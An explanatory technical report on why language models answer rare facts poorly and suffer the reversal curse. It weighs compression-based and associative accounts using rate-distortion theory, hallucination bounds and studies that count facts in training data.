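# Rare-fact errors and the reversal curse as evidence about what language models compress

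## Two patterns of error and two explanations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. It can answer many factual questions "closed-book", meaning without searching the web or consulting documents, so its answers must come from what it retained from training. Many of those answers are wrong, and two patterns stand out among the errors.

Models answer questions about common facts far better than questions about rare ones. A model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday will give 14 March, a date that many web pages repeat. Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, is much less famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025 and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn, and the prompt had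 asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

The other pattern is that a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") often cannot answer the question that runs from B to A. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. The curse applies to facts learned during training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 can infer "B is A".

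Both patterns are evidence about what a trained model contains. It might contain a compressed record of relations in the world, which is less accurate where the training text provided little evidence, or a large set of one-way links, each from a cue to what followed it in the training text.

### Training text and the long tail

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process runs over trillions of tokens, always from left to right. When training ends, the developers keep the weights, and the model no longer has access to the text.

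This report treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes the same format in knowledge bases such as Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The idea that a language model might hold something similar goes back at least to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues extracted facts from models using fill-in-the-blank sentences.

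A database can look up such a triple starting from either entity, but a sentence has to name one entity first. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives a model one exposure to the fact, with Cruise first. The forward question is then "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", and the reverse question is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

Exposures are very unevenly spread. Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law. In the law's basic form, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one (*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, 2026). Names follow a similar pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports counts for 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an open model. A few, such as the United States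 and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less.

If mentions of a million people followed Zipf's law exactly, the thousand most-mentioned people would take about 52 per cent of all mentions, while the half-million least-mentioned would share less than 5 per cent. Most people in that population are obscure, so most facts about people are long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text.

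### Why prediction is compression

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory tied prediction to compression. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can transmit a text by coding only what the model failed to predict. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The code length of the text is the total number of bits for all its tokens.

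Arithmetic coding is the standard way to get within a bit or two of this length. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of encoding "AIXI". The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval among the possible second letters and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, it writes a binary fraction that lies inside the remaining interval, in this case seven digits long. A well-predicted text leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to specify. The receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions to recover the text exactly.

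Next-token training minimises this same code length, averaged over the training text. Delétang and colleagues therefore describe it as a maximum-compression objective, and they tested language models as compressors. Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, shrank the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file to 8.3 per cent of their size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. If the weights are counted at two bytes each, the model and the compressed file together are about 140 times the size of the original. The 8.3 per cent also doesn't measure stored facts, because the model coded the file in chunks of 2,048 bytes, predicting each piece using the earlier part of the chunk as context, and much of such text is predictable from grammar and repetition alone.

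This coding is lossless, so the original text can be recovered exactly. A model with no information about a person gives each of 365 possible birthdays about the same probability, and encoding the right one takes about 8.5 bits. If the weights raise its probability to 0.9, encoding it takes 0.15 bits. Decoding recovers the birthday in both cases because the coded file supplies whatever bits the weights lack. A closed-book question comes without that file, so the model can't recover a birthday it has no information about.

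*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a two-part code, made up of the model and the data encoded with the model's help. Anything that exceeds the model's capacity has to go into the second part. A chatbot user has only the model, which on its own is a lossy record of the data. It takes fewer bits than exact recovery requires, so some of what it returns is wrong.

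The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the comparison to lossy compression famous in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He began with a Xerox photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013 to copy a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for regions that looked alike and printed it in place of each of them. The wrong numbers were perfectly legible, and Chiang argued that a chatbot's invented answers are compression artifacts of the same kind. The comparison explains well why wrong answers look plausible. It is less clear about what the model keeps a blurred copy of, since a blurred copy of sentences and a blurred copy of the relations behind them could both produce a wrong birthday.

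In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training is lossy because a model keeps only the information that helps it predict what comes next, much as an MP3 file drops frequencies that people cannot hear. They distinguish this from the lossless coding that Delétang and colleagues studied. They measured how much of the input survives in a model's internal activity while it processes text. The results support the general picture of selective loss, but they do not show which facts the weights hold or in what form.

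A wrong answer can have a cause other than compression. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes coverage error, where the fact was missing from the training data, from compression error, where the fact was in the data but the model stored it too coarsely.

### The relational and the associative reading

On the relational reading, the weights hold a lossy compression of relations in the world, and the model can use each relation in both directions. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." Chiang, who is more sceptical about what chatbots understand, notes that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program.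 By the same logic, the best way to compress a million sentences about families would be to store the family trees and generate the sentences from them.

Storage limits also support this view. Picking one woman out of a million takes about 20 bits. If each mother in the data has one child, a single 20-bit record is enough to answer both "who is his mother?" and "who is her son?", whereas two separate one-way links would take about 40 bits. It therefore seems that a model short of space should keep the single record and lose detail in its rarest records.

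The associative reading is based on how models are trained. Training rewards the model for predicting Pfeiffer after Cruise, but it rewards the reverse prediction only if the text also contains the names in that order. Without such text, on this view, the model forms a link in one direction only. Research on the inner workings of transformers, the standard design for language models, lends some support. Berglund and colleagues cite studies that describe facts as "directed, key-value pairs" in a model's feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each position separately. A key-value store returns the value when given the key, but *DiffER* (2026) notes that reaching the value does not bring back the key.

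A small calculation makes the difference exact. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, write down the simplest form of an associative memory. Each entity u gets an arbitrary vector e(u), and a matrix W holds the links. The score for continuing from u to v is

score(u → v) = e(u)ᵀ W e(v).

Storing the link from Cruise to Pfeiffer means adding e(Cruise) e(Pfeiffer)ᵀ to W. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the score from Cruise to Pfeiffer is 1 and the score from Pfeiffer to Cruise is 0, so the link can't be used to recover Cruise from Pfeiffer.

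Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast this lookup table, which is precise, with a "geometric" memory, in which training places the vectors of related entities close together and retrieval is approximate. In its simplest form, the score for entities u and v is e(u)·e(v), which is the same whichever entity comes first. Such a memory is close to what the relational reading needs. However, the contrast was introduced to explain how models find paths through a network, and for the large networks the models were trained on every link in both directions. The symmetry is a property of the formula, and the main experiments do not show a model acquiring it from one-way text.

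Compression is consistent with both readings. A model with too little room for all its one-way links would also have to drop or blur some of them, and losing the rare ones would harm its predictions least. The readings differ on whether the model stores relations or steps from one piece of text to the next.

### What each reading predicts

The readings give different answers on four tests, although on the first the difference is a fine one.

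| Test | Relational reading | Associative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by frequency | Rises with exposures to the fact, whichever order they came in | Rises with exposures in the order that the question follows |
| Accuracy by direction | Similar in both directions, if the two questions are equally hard | High in the forward direction; near chance in reverse unless the text contained both orders |
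| Storage cost of both directions | Little more than the cost of one | About twice the cost of one |
| Recovery of a failed answer | A blurred fact stays lost; a reverse failure on a well-stored fact should yield to a better cue | A reverse failure yields only if the original cue comes back into play; a link that never formed stays missing |

A simple decline in accuracy from famous people to obscure ones fits both explanations. To use frequency to tell them apart, a researcher has to count how often the training data states a fact in each order, which ordinary counts of a name's appearances don't show.

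Real examples of the reversal curse are hard to interpret, although direction looks like more decisive evidence than rarity. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is rarely mentioned, and most text that does mention her probably starts with her son, Tom Cruise, so that example doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of order. Berglund and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training text and called their conclusions from celebrities tentative. Some questions also get harder when reversed for reasons unrelated to storage. For example, asking who was born on 14 March is harder than asking for Einstein's birthday because many people share that date.

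*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts storing a fact as a single "direction-agnostic" representation with adding a second memory entry that has its own index. The distinction matters even when a model answers correctly in both directions, because either form of storage could produce those answers.

The recovery test depends on the distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) between encoding (whether the weights contain a fact in retrievable form) and recall (whether an ordinary question brings it out). Researchers can look for encoded facts by offering a list of possible answers or by letting the model reason at length before it replies. Recovery by either method shows that the fact is encoded, but is compatible with one-way storage. Suppose a model has only the link from Cruise to his mother, and a multiple-choice question offers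 Cruise among four possible sons of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The model can follow the link from each name to that person's mother and pick the one that matches. It can do the same with candidates it lists while reasoning. Recovery from Pfeiffer's name alone, with no candidates to check, would be stronger evidence that the link is stored in both directions.

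## What theory says a memory-limited compressor should forget

A badly stored fact adds to the code length each time it appears, so rare facts are the cheapest for a model to lose. Pan and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem. Let p_i be the share of questions that concern fact i, m_i the bits of memory spent on it, and D_i(m_i) the distortion, which is the error that remains on fact i at that amount of memory. If the memory holds C bits in total, the problem is to

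minimise Σ p_i D_i(m_i), subject to Σ m_i ≤ C and every m_i ≥ 0.

### Four facts and a few bits

Suppose there are only four facts, which come up in the ratio 8:4:2:1, and each bit allocated to a fact halves its error, so a fact with m bits has error D = 2^(−m). With no memory, every answer is wrong, and the errors weighted by frequency are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first bit goes to the most common fact, where it reduces the weighted error by 4, compared with only 0.5 for the rarest. The weighted errors are then 4, 4, 2 and 1, so the next two bits go to the two most common facts, one each. Three facts now have a weighted error of 2, and each gets one of the next three bits.

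| Total memory | Bits per fact, commonest to rarest | Error on each fact | Sum of weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 |
| 3 bits | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1, 1 | 7 |
| 6 bits | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 4 |
| 10 bits | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 2 |

Splitting six bits evenly would leave a sum of 5.3 instead of 4. The best split gives no memory to facts below a cutoff, and the cutoff moves down the tail as memory grows.

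In general, an ideal memory-limited compressor has a threshold frequency θ, which falls as memory grows. It uses log2(p/θ) bits to store a fact whose frequency p is above θ, leaving an error of θ/p, so a fact that appears twice as often is half as likely to be wrong. It stores nothing about a fact whose frequency is at or below θ, even if that fact appeared many times in the data.

### A tail that follows a power law

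Pan and colleagues solve the problem for an infinite list of facts whose frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−1/α), where i is the fact's rank and α lies between 0 and 1. Each fact is a "knowledge cluster", a set of questions with their answers, and distortion is the extra code length that an imperfect record adds. They prove that the smallest achievable total distortion shrinks in proportion to C^(1−1/α), where C is the memory capacity. The rank of the last cluster to get any memory grows in proportion to C.

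Half of the proof is a counting argument. If every cluster needs at least c bits before its error drops below a certain floor, then C bits can bring at most C/c clusters below that floor. The best choice is the C/c most frequent clusters, and the frequencies of the rest add up to a total proportional to C^(1−1/α). For the other half, Pan and colleagues assume that error falls at least exponentially with memory, as in the four-fact case, and show that a suitable split of the bits among clusters reaches the same rate.

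The exponent determines how much a larger model gains. Pan and colleagues estimate that 1/α is between 1.35 and 1.5 for FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, based on how loss fell with model size and data in their own training runs. At 1.5, quadrupling the memory lets a model store four times as many clusters and lowers the minimum frequency it can store by a factor of eight, but only halves the excess code length. Larger models should keep storing rarer clusters, but each added unit of memory should reduce the excess code length by less.

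Two of the assumptions affect what the result can show about language models. First, Pan and colleagues treat the clusters as independent, which means that once the model is known, learning about one cluster gives no further information about any other. This is why the memory spent on different clusters adds up. Real facts often break this condition. For example, a person's birthplace is a good guide to their nationality, and a good compressor would exploit the overlap.

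The other assumption, the exact shape of the distortion curve, determines how sharp the cutoff is. Suppose instead that every fact has one of ten equally likely answers and that distortion is measured by the code length of the answer. Each bit stored about a fact then shortens that code by one bit each time the fact comes up, until all 3.32 bits (log2 10) are stored. The best plan is to store the most common fact completely before starting on the next, so almost no facts are partially stored and the cutoff is abrupt. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes a similar effect for mixtures of data sources. Changing the proportion of one source changes how much a unit of capacity used for that source would reduce loss, so the best allocation can shift abruptly. Ideal compression is therefore compatible with either an abrupt or a gradual drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues trained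 small models on invented biographies and found a frequency below which facts stayed unlearned.

### Facts that were seen but stored too coarsely

Pan and colleagues' result shows which facts suffer. Wang, Xu and Guo, in *The Cost of Compression*, ask how much compression error a shortage of memory must cause and how much coverage error comes on top of it. Their setting has N possible questions, each with K possible answers. The correct answers are random, so there is no pattern to exploit. The learner sees M of the facts, compresses them into B bits, and then answers questions drawn evenly from all N. Its average error E satisfies

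E ≥ (M/N) δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The right-hand term is coverage error. A fraction 1 − M/N of the questions are about unseen facts, and a guess among K answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The left-hand term is compression error. B/M is the memory available per seen fact, and δ*(r) is the smallest fraction of wrong answers that any code can achieve with r bits per fact.

Shannon's rate-distortion theory supplies δ*. To keep the share of wrong answers down to D, a code needs

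R(D) = log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1) bits per fact,

where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D), and δ* is this function read backwards. The formula comes from counting. There are K^M possible answer sheets for M facts. If a fraction D of the entries may be wrong, one stored sheet can stand in for every sheet that differs from it in about DM places. The terms h(D) and D log2(K − 1) count the ways to choose those places and fill them with other answers. Fewer distinct sheets need storing, so each fact costs fewer bits.

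The bound follows from the memory's limited capacity. A memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it carries at most B bits of information about the M answers, and nothing the learner computes from it can carry more. If the learner's answers on seen facts have error D, they carry at least M × R(D) bits. R(D) is therefore at most B/M, which means D is at least δ*(B/M). Weighting the errors on seen and unseen questions by their shares gives the bound.

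With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. If the learner spreads the same 160 bits over 500 facts, each gets 0.32 bits, and the error rate is at least 0.653, compared with 0.9 for guessing. The learner has seen all 500 facts, but further training on them cannot reduce the error below 0.653.

### Selective and forced storage

Wang, Xu and Guo distinguish two ways of using limited memory. Under forced storage, all the seen facts share the memory. Under selective storage, the learner stores only some of them and guesses on the rest. Extra facts can't harm an ideal selective learner, because it can ignore them, but under forced storage every new fact takes memory from the others. With 160 bits and 5,000 possible questions, raising the number of seen facts from 50 to 2,000 under forced storage raises the minimum error on seen facts from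 0.011 to 0.787. Even so, the minimum error over all the questions falls from 0.891 to 0.855, because fewer questions concern unseen facts.

When all facts are equally common, a learner short of memory does better to spread its memory over many facts than to store a few exactly. Storing 48 facts exactly gives an overall error of 0.891, while an ideal code spread over 500 facts gives 0.875. Of the 500 facts the learner has seen, the exact code gets about 93 right, 48 from memory and the rest by lucky guesses. The spread code can get about 174 right.

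A simple scheme shows how this is possible. It divides the facts into groups of ten, records only the most common answer in each group, and gives that answer for all ten facts. Each recorded answer takes 3.32 bits. By chance, the most common answer is right for about 2.75 of the ten facts on average, so 160 bits yield about 134 correct answers out of 500. Better codes share information across larger groups.

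The cutoff in the four-fact case therefore comes from unequal frequencies, not from a memory limit alone. Wang, Xu and Guo draw their questions evenly, so their bound doesn't determine which facts should be forgotten first. If the frequencies were unequal and the measure were still the share of wrong answers, an ideal code would favour common facts but still give rare ones some memory. This is because the curve δ* is steepest at zero bits, so the first small amount of memory given to any fact helps the most. Accuracy would decline gradually as facts became rarer, with no cutoff.

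The bound also assumes that the learner has a list of the questions it has seen, which doesn't count toward the B bits used to store answers. Recording which 48 of 5,000 questions the memory covers would take about 387 bits, more than twice the 160 bits for the answers. A model isn't given this list, so it has to store one in its weights or work without one.

### One stored fact that answers two questions

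Real facts are less isolated than random labels. In the structured version of the bound, one base fact settles c different questions, whose answers follow from it by known one-to-one rules. If the learner sees M base facts, the bound becomes

E ≥ (cM/N) δ*(B/M) + (1 − cM/N)(1 − 1/K).

The memory per base fact is still B/M, but each fact now answers c questions. With 160 bits of memory, 250 seen facts and 5,000 questions, the minimum overall error is 0.882 if the facts are unrelated and 0.716 if each fact answers ten questions.

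Reversal would be the case c = 2, where a single record serves both directions. Suppose there are 50 such facts and 160 bits. With one record per fact, each record gets 3.2 bits, which is nearly enough for exact storage, and the error in either direction can be as low as 0.011. If each direction needs its own record, there are 100 records with 1.6 bits each, and the error is at least 0.275.

This fits reversal only loosely, though. A reversible relation needs a different answer for each person, so fifty people need at least fifty possible answers, not ten. The larger set changes the figures, but reversal still doubles the number of entries. A more serious problem is that the structured bound assumes the learner can already derive each answer from the base fact by "known rules". In the reverse direction, the learner would have to start from the mother's name and find the record that contains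 it, which a model can't do according to the associative reading.

### Errors about rare facts without any memory limit

Another line of theory predicts errors on rare facts even for a learner with unlimited memory. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They contrast these with systematic facts, such as sums, which a learner can work out without having seen them.

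Their argument starts from an estimator due to Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear nowhere else in the sample, about 20 per cent of further statements will concern people not in the sample.

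The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. Since about 20 per cent of real statements about birthdays are absent from the training data, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements a calibrated model produces must be absent from it too. The model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

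Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with probability of at least 99 per cent, is

rate of false statements ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and MF is the share of them whose fact appears only once. The bound requires "regularity", meaning that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true, given the training data. Kalai and Vempala also give versions with weaker conditions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements.

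Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to a model that answers questions and can reply "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, n. For birthdays in a fixed format, each question has 364 wrong answers, and with 99 per cent probability

error ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ,

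where δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the bound is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and about 19 per cent for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and errs at close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

They derive it by turning the model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. No classifier can do better than chance on birthdays that were absent from training, and they prove that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Training for short code length favours calibration because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would shorten the code. The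 argument covers base models, which have had only this kind of training. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 are consistent with the argument, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and later training made it less so. However, calibration on multiple-choice questions is not the same as calibration over everything a model might write.

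*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) observes that simple counts from the training data give an estimate of a model's error rate if the model is sufficiently well calibrated. However, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried treating Kalai and Vempala's inequality as an equation and found that the coefficients varied considerably with model type, model capacity and the data. The share of facts seen once in training gives a lower bound on the error rate but is less reliable for predicting the rate itself.

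In this account, a learner with unlimited memory can recall every singleton, because each one was in the training data. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts the learner never saw, so the theory concerns coverage error. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that it gives no statistical reason to err on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to published articles. Models invent such references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

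Both accounts therefore predict that accuracy falls along the tail, so that pattern can't decide between them. Pan and colleagues themselves derive such a pattern without a memory limit. In a separate theorem, they assume that the error on a cluster is inversely proportional to the number of times it has appeared. The excess code length then falls as N^(α−1), where N is here the number of training examples. When the exponent 1/α is 1.5, eight times as much text halves the excess.

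The accounts make different predictions about facts seen many times. A learner with unlimited memory should get a fact right after seeing it a hundred times, but a learner whose memory is full may still get it wrong after any number of exposures if enough other facts are more common. A researcher looking for compression error therefore needs facts that were certainly in the training data, preferably many times.

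### Confident errors about things that are not facts

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows why a model with limited memory might confidently assert falsehoods, rather than simply forget what it can't store, as compression theory might suggest. The paper treats factual memory as a membership test, in which the facts are a small random subset of a large universe of plausible claims. The learner sees all the facts and compresses them into a limited memory. It then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is a fact. Every claim outside the subset counts as false. This closed world removes coverage error, so the argument from unseen facts doesn't apply.

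When facts are a vanishingly small share of the universe, the minimum memory per fact is

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of scores on non-facts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how distinguishable two distributions are. Here it is the average evidence, in bits, that a fact's score provides for its being a fact. If the two distributions were identical, the scores would be useless and would need no memory.

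Guo and Li then show that when the penalty for a score is logarithmic, as it is in language-model training, only one choice of score distributions uses the least memory. All facts get the same high score, x*. Most non-facts get a score of 0, but a share q* of them also get x*. This requires log2(1/q*) bits of memory per fact, so with 10 bits per fact, about one non-fact in 1,024 gets the same score as a fact.

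That small share can still be a large number. Suppose the facts are 10,000 valid identity numbers out of the 10 trillion possible thirteen-digit numbers. At 10 bits per fact, nearly 10 billion invalid numbers get the same score as the valid ones, so any threshold that excludes them also excludes the valid numbers. Getting this down to about one invalid number would take roughly 43 bits per fact. Wang, Xu and Guo leave out this memory requirement by giving the learner a list of questions that doesn't count toward its memory. With that list, the learner could answer the 48 questions it had stored and decline all the others without error.

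Guo and Li's theorem concerns a different decision from the one in Pan and colleagues' problem. Its facts all carry the same weight, so it gives no reason to expect rare facts to fare worse than common ones, but it does describe the form that errors take. Under its conditions, the best code keeps full confidence in every fact and assigns the same confidence to some falsehoods, rather than lowering its confidence across the board or forgetting some of the facts.

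### From ideal codes to trained models

These theorems describe either the best possible code or a limit that no code can beat, and a trained model need not be close to either. Pan and colleagues call their optimal model "omniscient" because they construct it directly from the true distribution of the data and limit only its memory. Gradient training would favour common facts even in a model with space to spare, because a common fact leads to more weight adjustments. A model could therefore show the predicted frequency pattern without being near its capacity.

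Some evidence suggests that gradient training can come close to an ideal code on a simple task. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of fifteen letters. Some false strings received the same high scores as the true ones, as the theorem predicts. The scores carried about 12 per cent more information than the minimum required for the errors the models made. When Guo and Li adapted a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognise 10,000 identity numbers or book numbers, the excess was 14 to 22 per cent. These models learned from labelled examples of falsehoods, which ordinary training text rarely provides, and all their facts were equally common. The results support the prediction about confident errors but do not test whether training drops the facts that an ideal code would drop.

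None of the theorems depend on the order in which a text states a fact. A membership test applies to a complete claim, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), so a learner given either name could look for the other by testing every candidate. With a million candidates and 20 bits per fact, about one wrong candidate would pass the test. But this requires a memory that scores whole claims, and the theorem does not show that next-token training produces one.

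In Pan and colleagues' problem, the way the analyst draws the clusters determines how the forward and reverse questions are related. If both questions are in the same cluster, they share its memory by definition. If they are in different clusters, the independence assumption rules out the information they have in common.

The frequencies p_i are another problem for the idea that a shortage of memory favours two-way storage, because they count only the questions that come up in the training text. If the text states a fact in only one order, the reverse question has a frequency of zero, and a two-way record saves the same code length as a one-way link. A single record has an advantage in the c = 2 case only when the compressor has to predict in both directions, so the text must state at least some facts in both orders. For a fact stated in only one order, optimal compression of the text is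 consistent with perfect forward recall and either success or complete failure in reverse.

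## How accuracy follows the number of times a fact appears in training text

When a developer publishes a model's training text, researchers can directly measure how accuracy falls as facts become rarer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. A search for one wording of a fact would miss most of the supporting text, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

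Because names are ambiguous, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that matches each mention of a name to a database entry. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections and took their questions from two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To check the counts, they read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something useful. Including both groups gives a precision of about 60 per cent, but only about three in every ten counted documents state the fact.

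Even with such rough counts, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also rose overall with the number of documents that mentioned one entity, such as Dante or Florence, whether or not they mentioned the other. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither single-entity count was related to accuracy, so frequent mentions of each entity don't help a model much if the text rarely mentions them together.

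### Are questions about rare facts just harder?

Kandpal and colleagues also compared models with people on Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text available, so the researchers scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. Models given the right paragraph in the prompt showed the same trend as people. Rare-fact questions are therefore not harder to understand, though they could still be harder to guess, since none of the people had to answer from memory.

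Kandpal and colleagues addressed that problem by keeping the questions the same and changing the training text. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model did badly on them too.

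The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The experiment is good evidence that exposure causes accuracy. However, it cut every count to roughly zero, so it doesn't measure what happens when a fact goes from 1,000 exposures to 100, which is the comparison that matters most for compression.

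### A forecast that later models overtook

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending this line to human accuracy gave an impractically large model, with a quadrillion (10^15) weights according to the paper's introduction and more than 10^18 according to its detailed analysis.

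Later models have done better than this forecast. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights as BLOOM-176B, answers 75 per cent of TriviaQA and 45 per cent of Natural Questions without searching. Those scores combine common and rare questions, but they show how much accuracy can rise without an increase in size. The forecast assumed that only size would change, but developers have also changed the training text and methods.

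More text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts, though. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of the five collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A new web collection mostly repeats facts that are already common.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Its test set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, many about obscure subjects, and measures popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 20-billion-weight model scored 16 per cent and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. Accuracy did not follow popularity for every relation. Models often named the right country for an obscure subject, probably because they could guess it from the subject's name. A correct answer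 about a rare entity is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact.

### Newer counts in open training text

Page views and document counts measure exposure only indirectly. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) measured it more directly by training eight small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counting the sentences that mention both entities in a fact. To test a fact, the study gave the model one complete statement for each possible answer and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was between 26 and 33 per cent on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and between 79 and 89 per cent on the rest. The four models that were not transformers showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to transformers.

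Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to these results, in which the error rate on a fact that occurs x times is

error = 0.88 / (1 + x)^α.

The exponent α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120 and was higher for larger models. Even at 0.120, halving the error takes about 320 times as many occurrences. An ideal code of the kind described earlier, in which each extra bit halves the error, needs only twice as many. The fitted curve is too flat at the top, since it predicts 71 per cent accuracy at 10,000 occurrences for a model that scored 85 per cent on all facts above 1,024. Counting sentences that mention both entities without stating the fact would also flatten it. Still, a gap this wide suggests that these models were far from that ideal, or that their facts differed in difficulty for reasons other than frequency.

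All eight models trained on the same text. Larger models did better on the less common facts but not consistently better on the most common ones. Coverage error can't explain this, because a fact missing from the text is missing for every model.

OLMo is a family of open models whose developers publish the full training text, so researchers can count exposures at a much larger scale. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of recall was 0.93.

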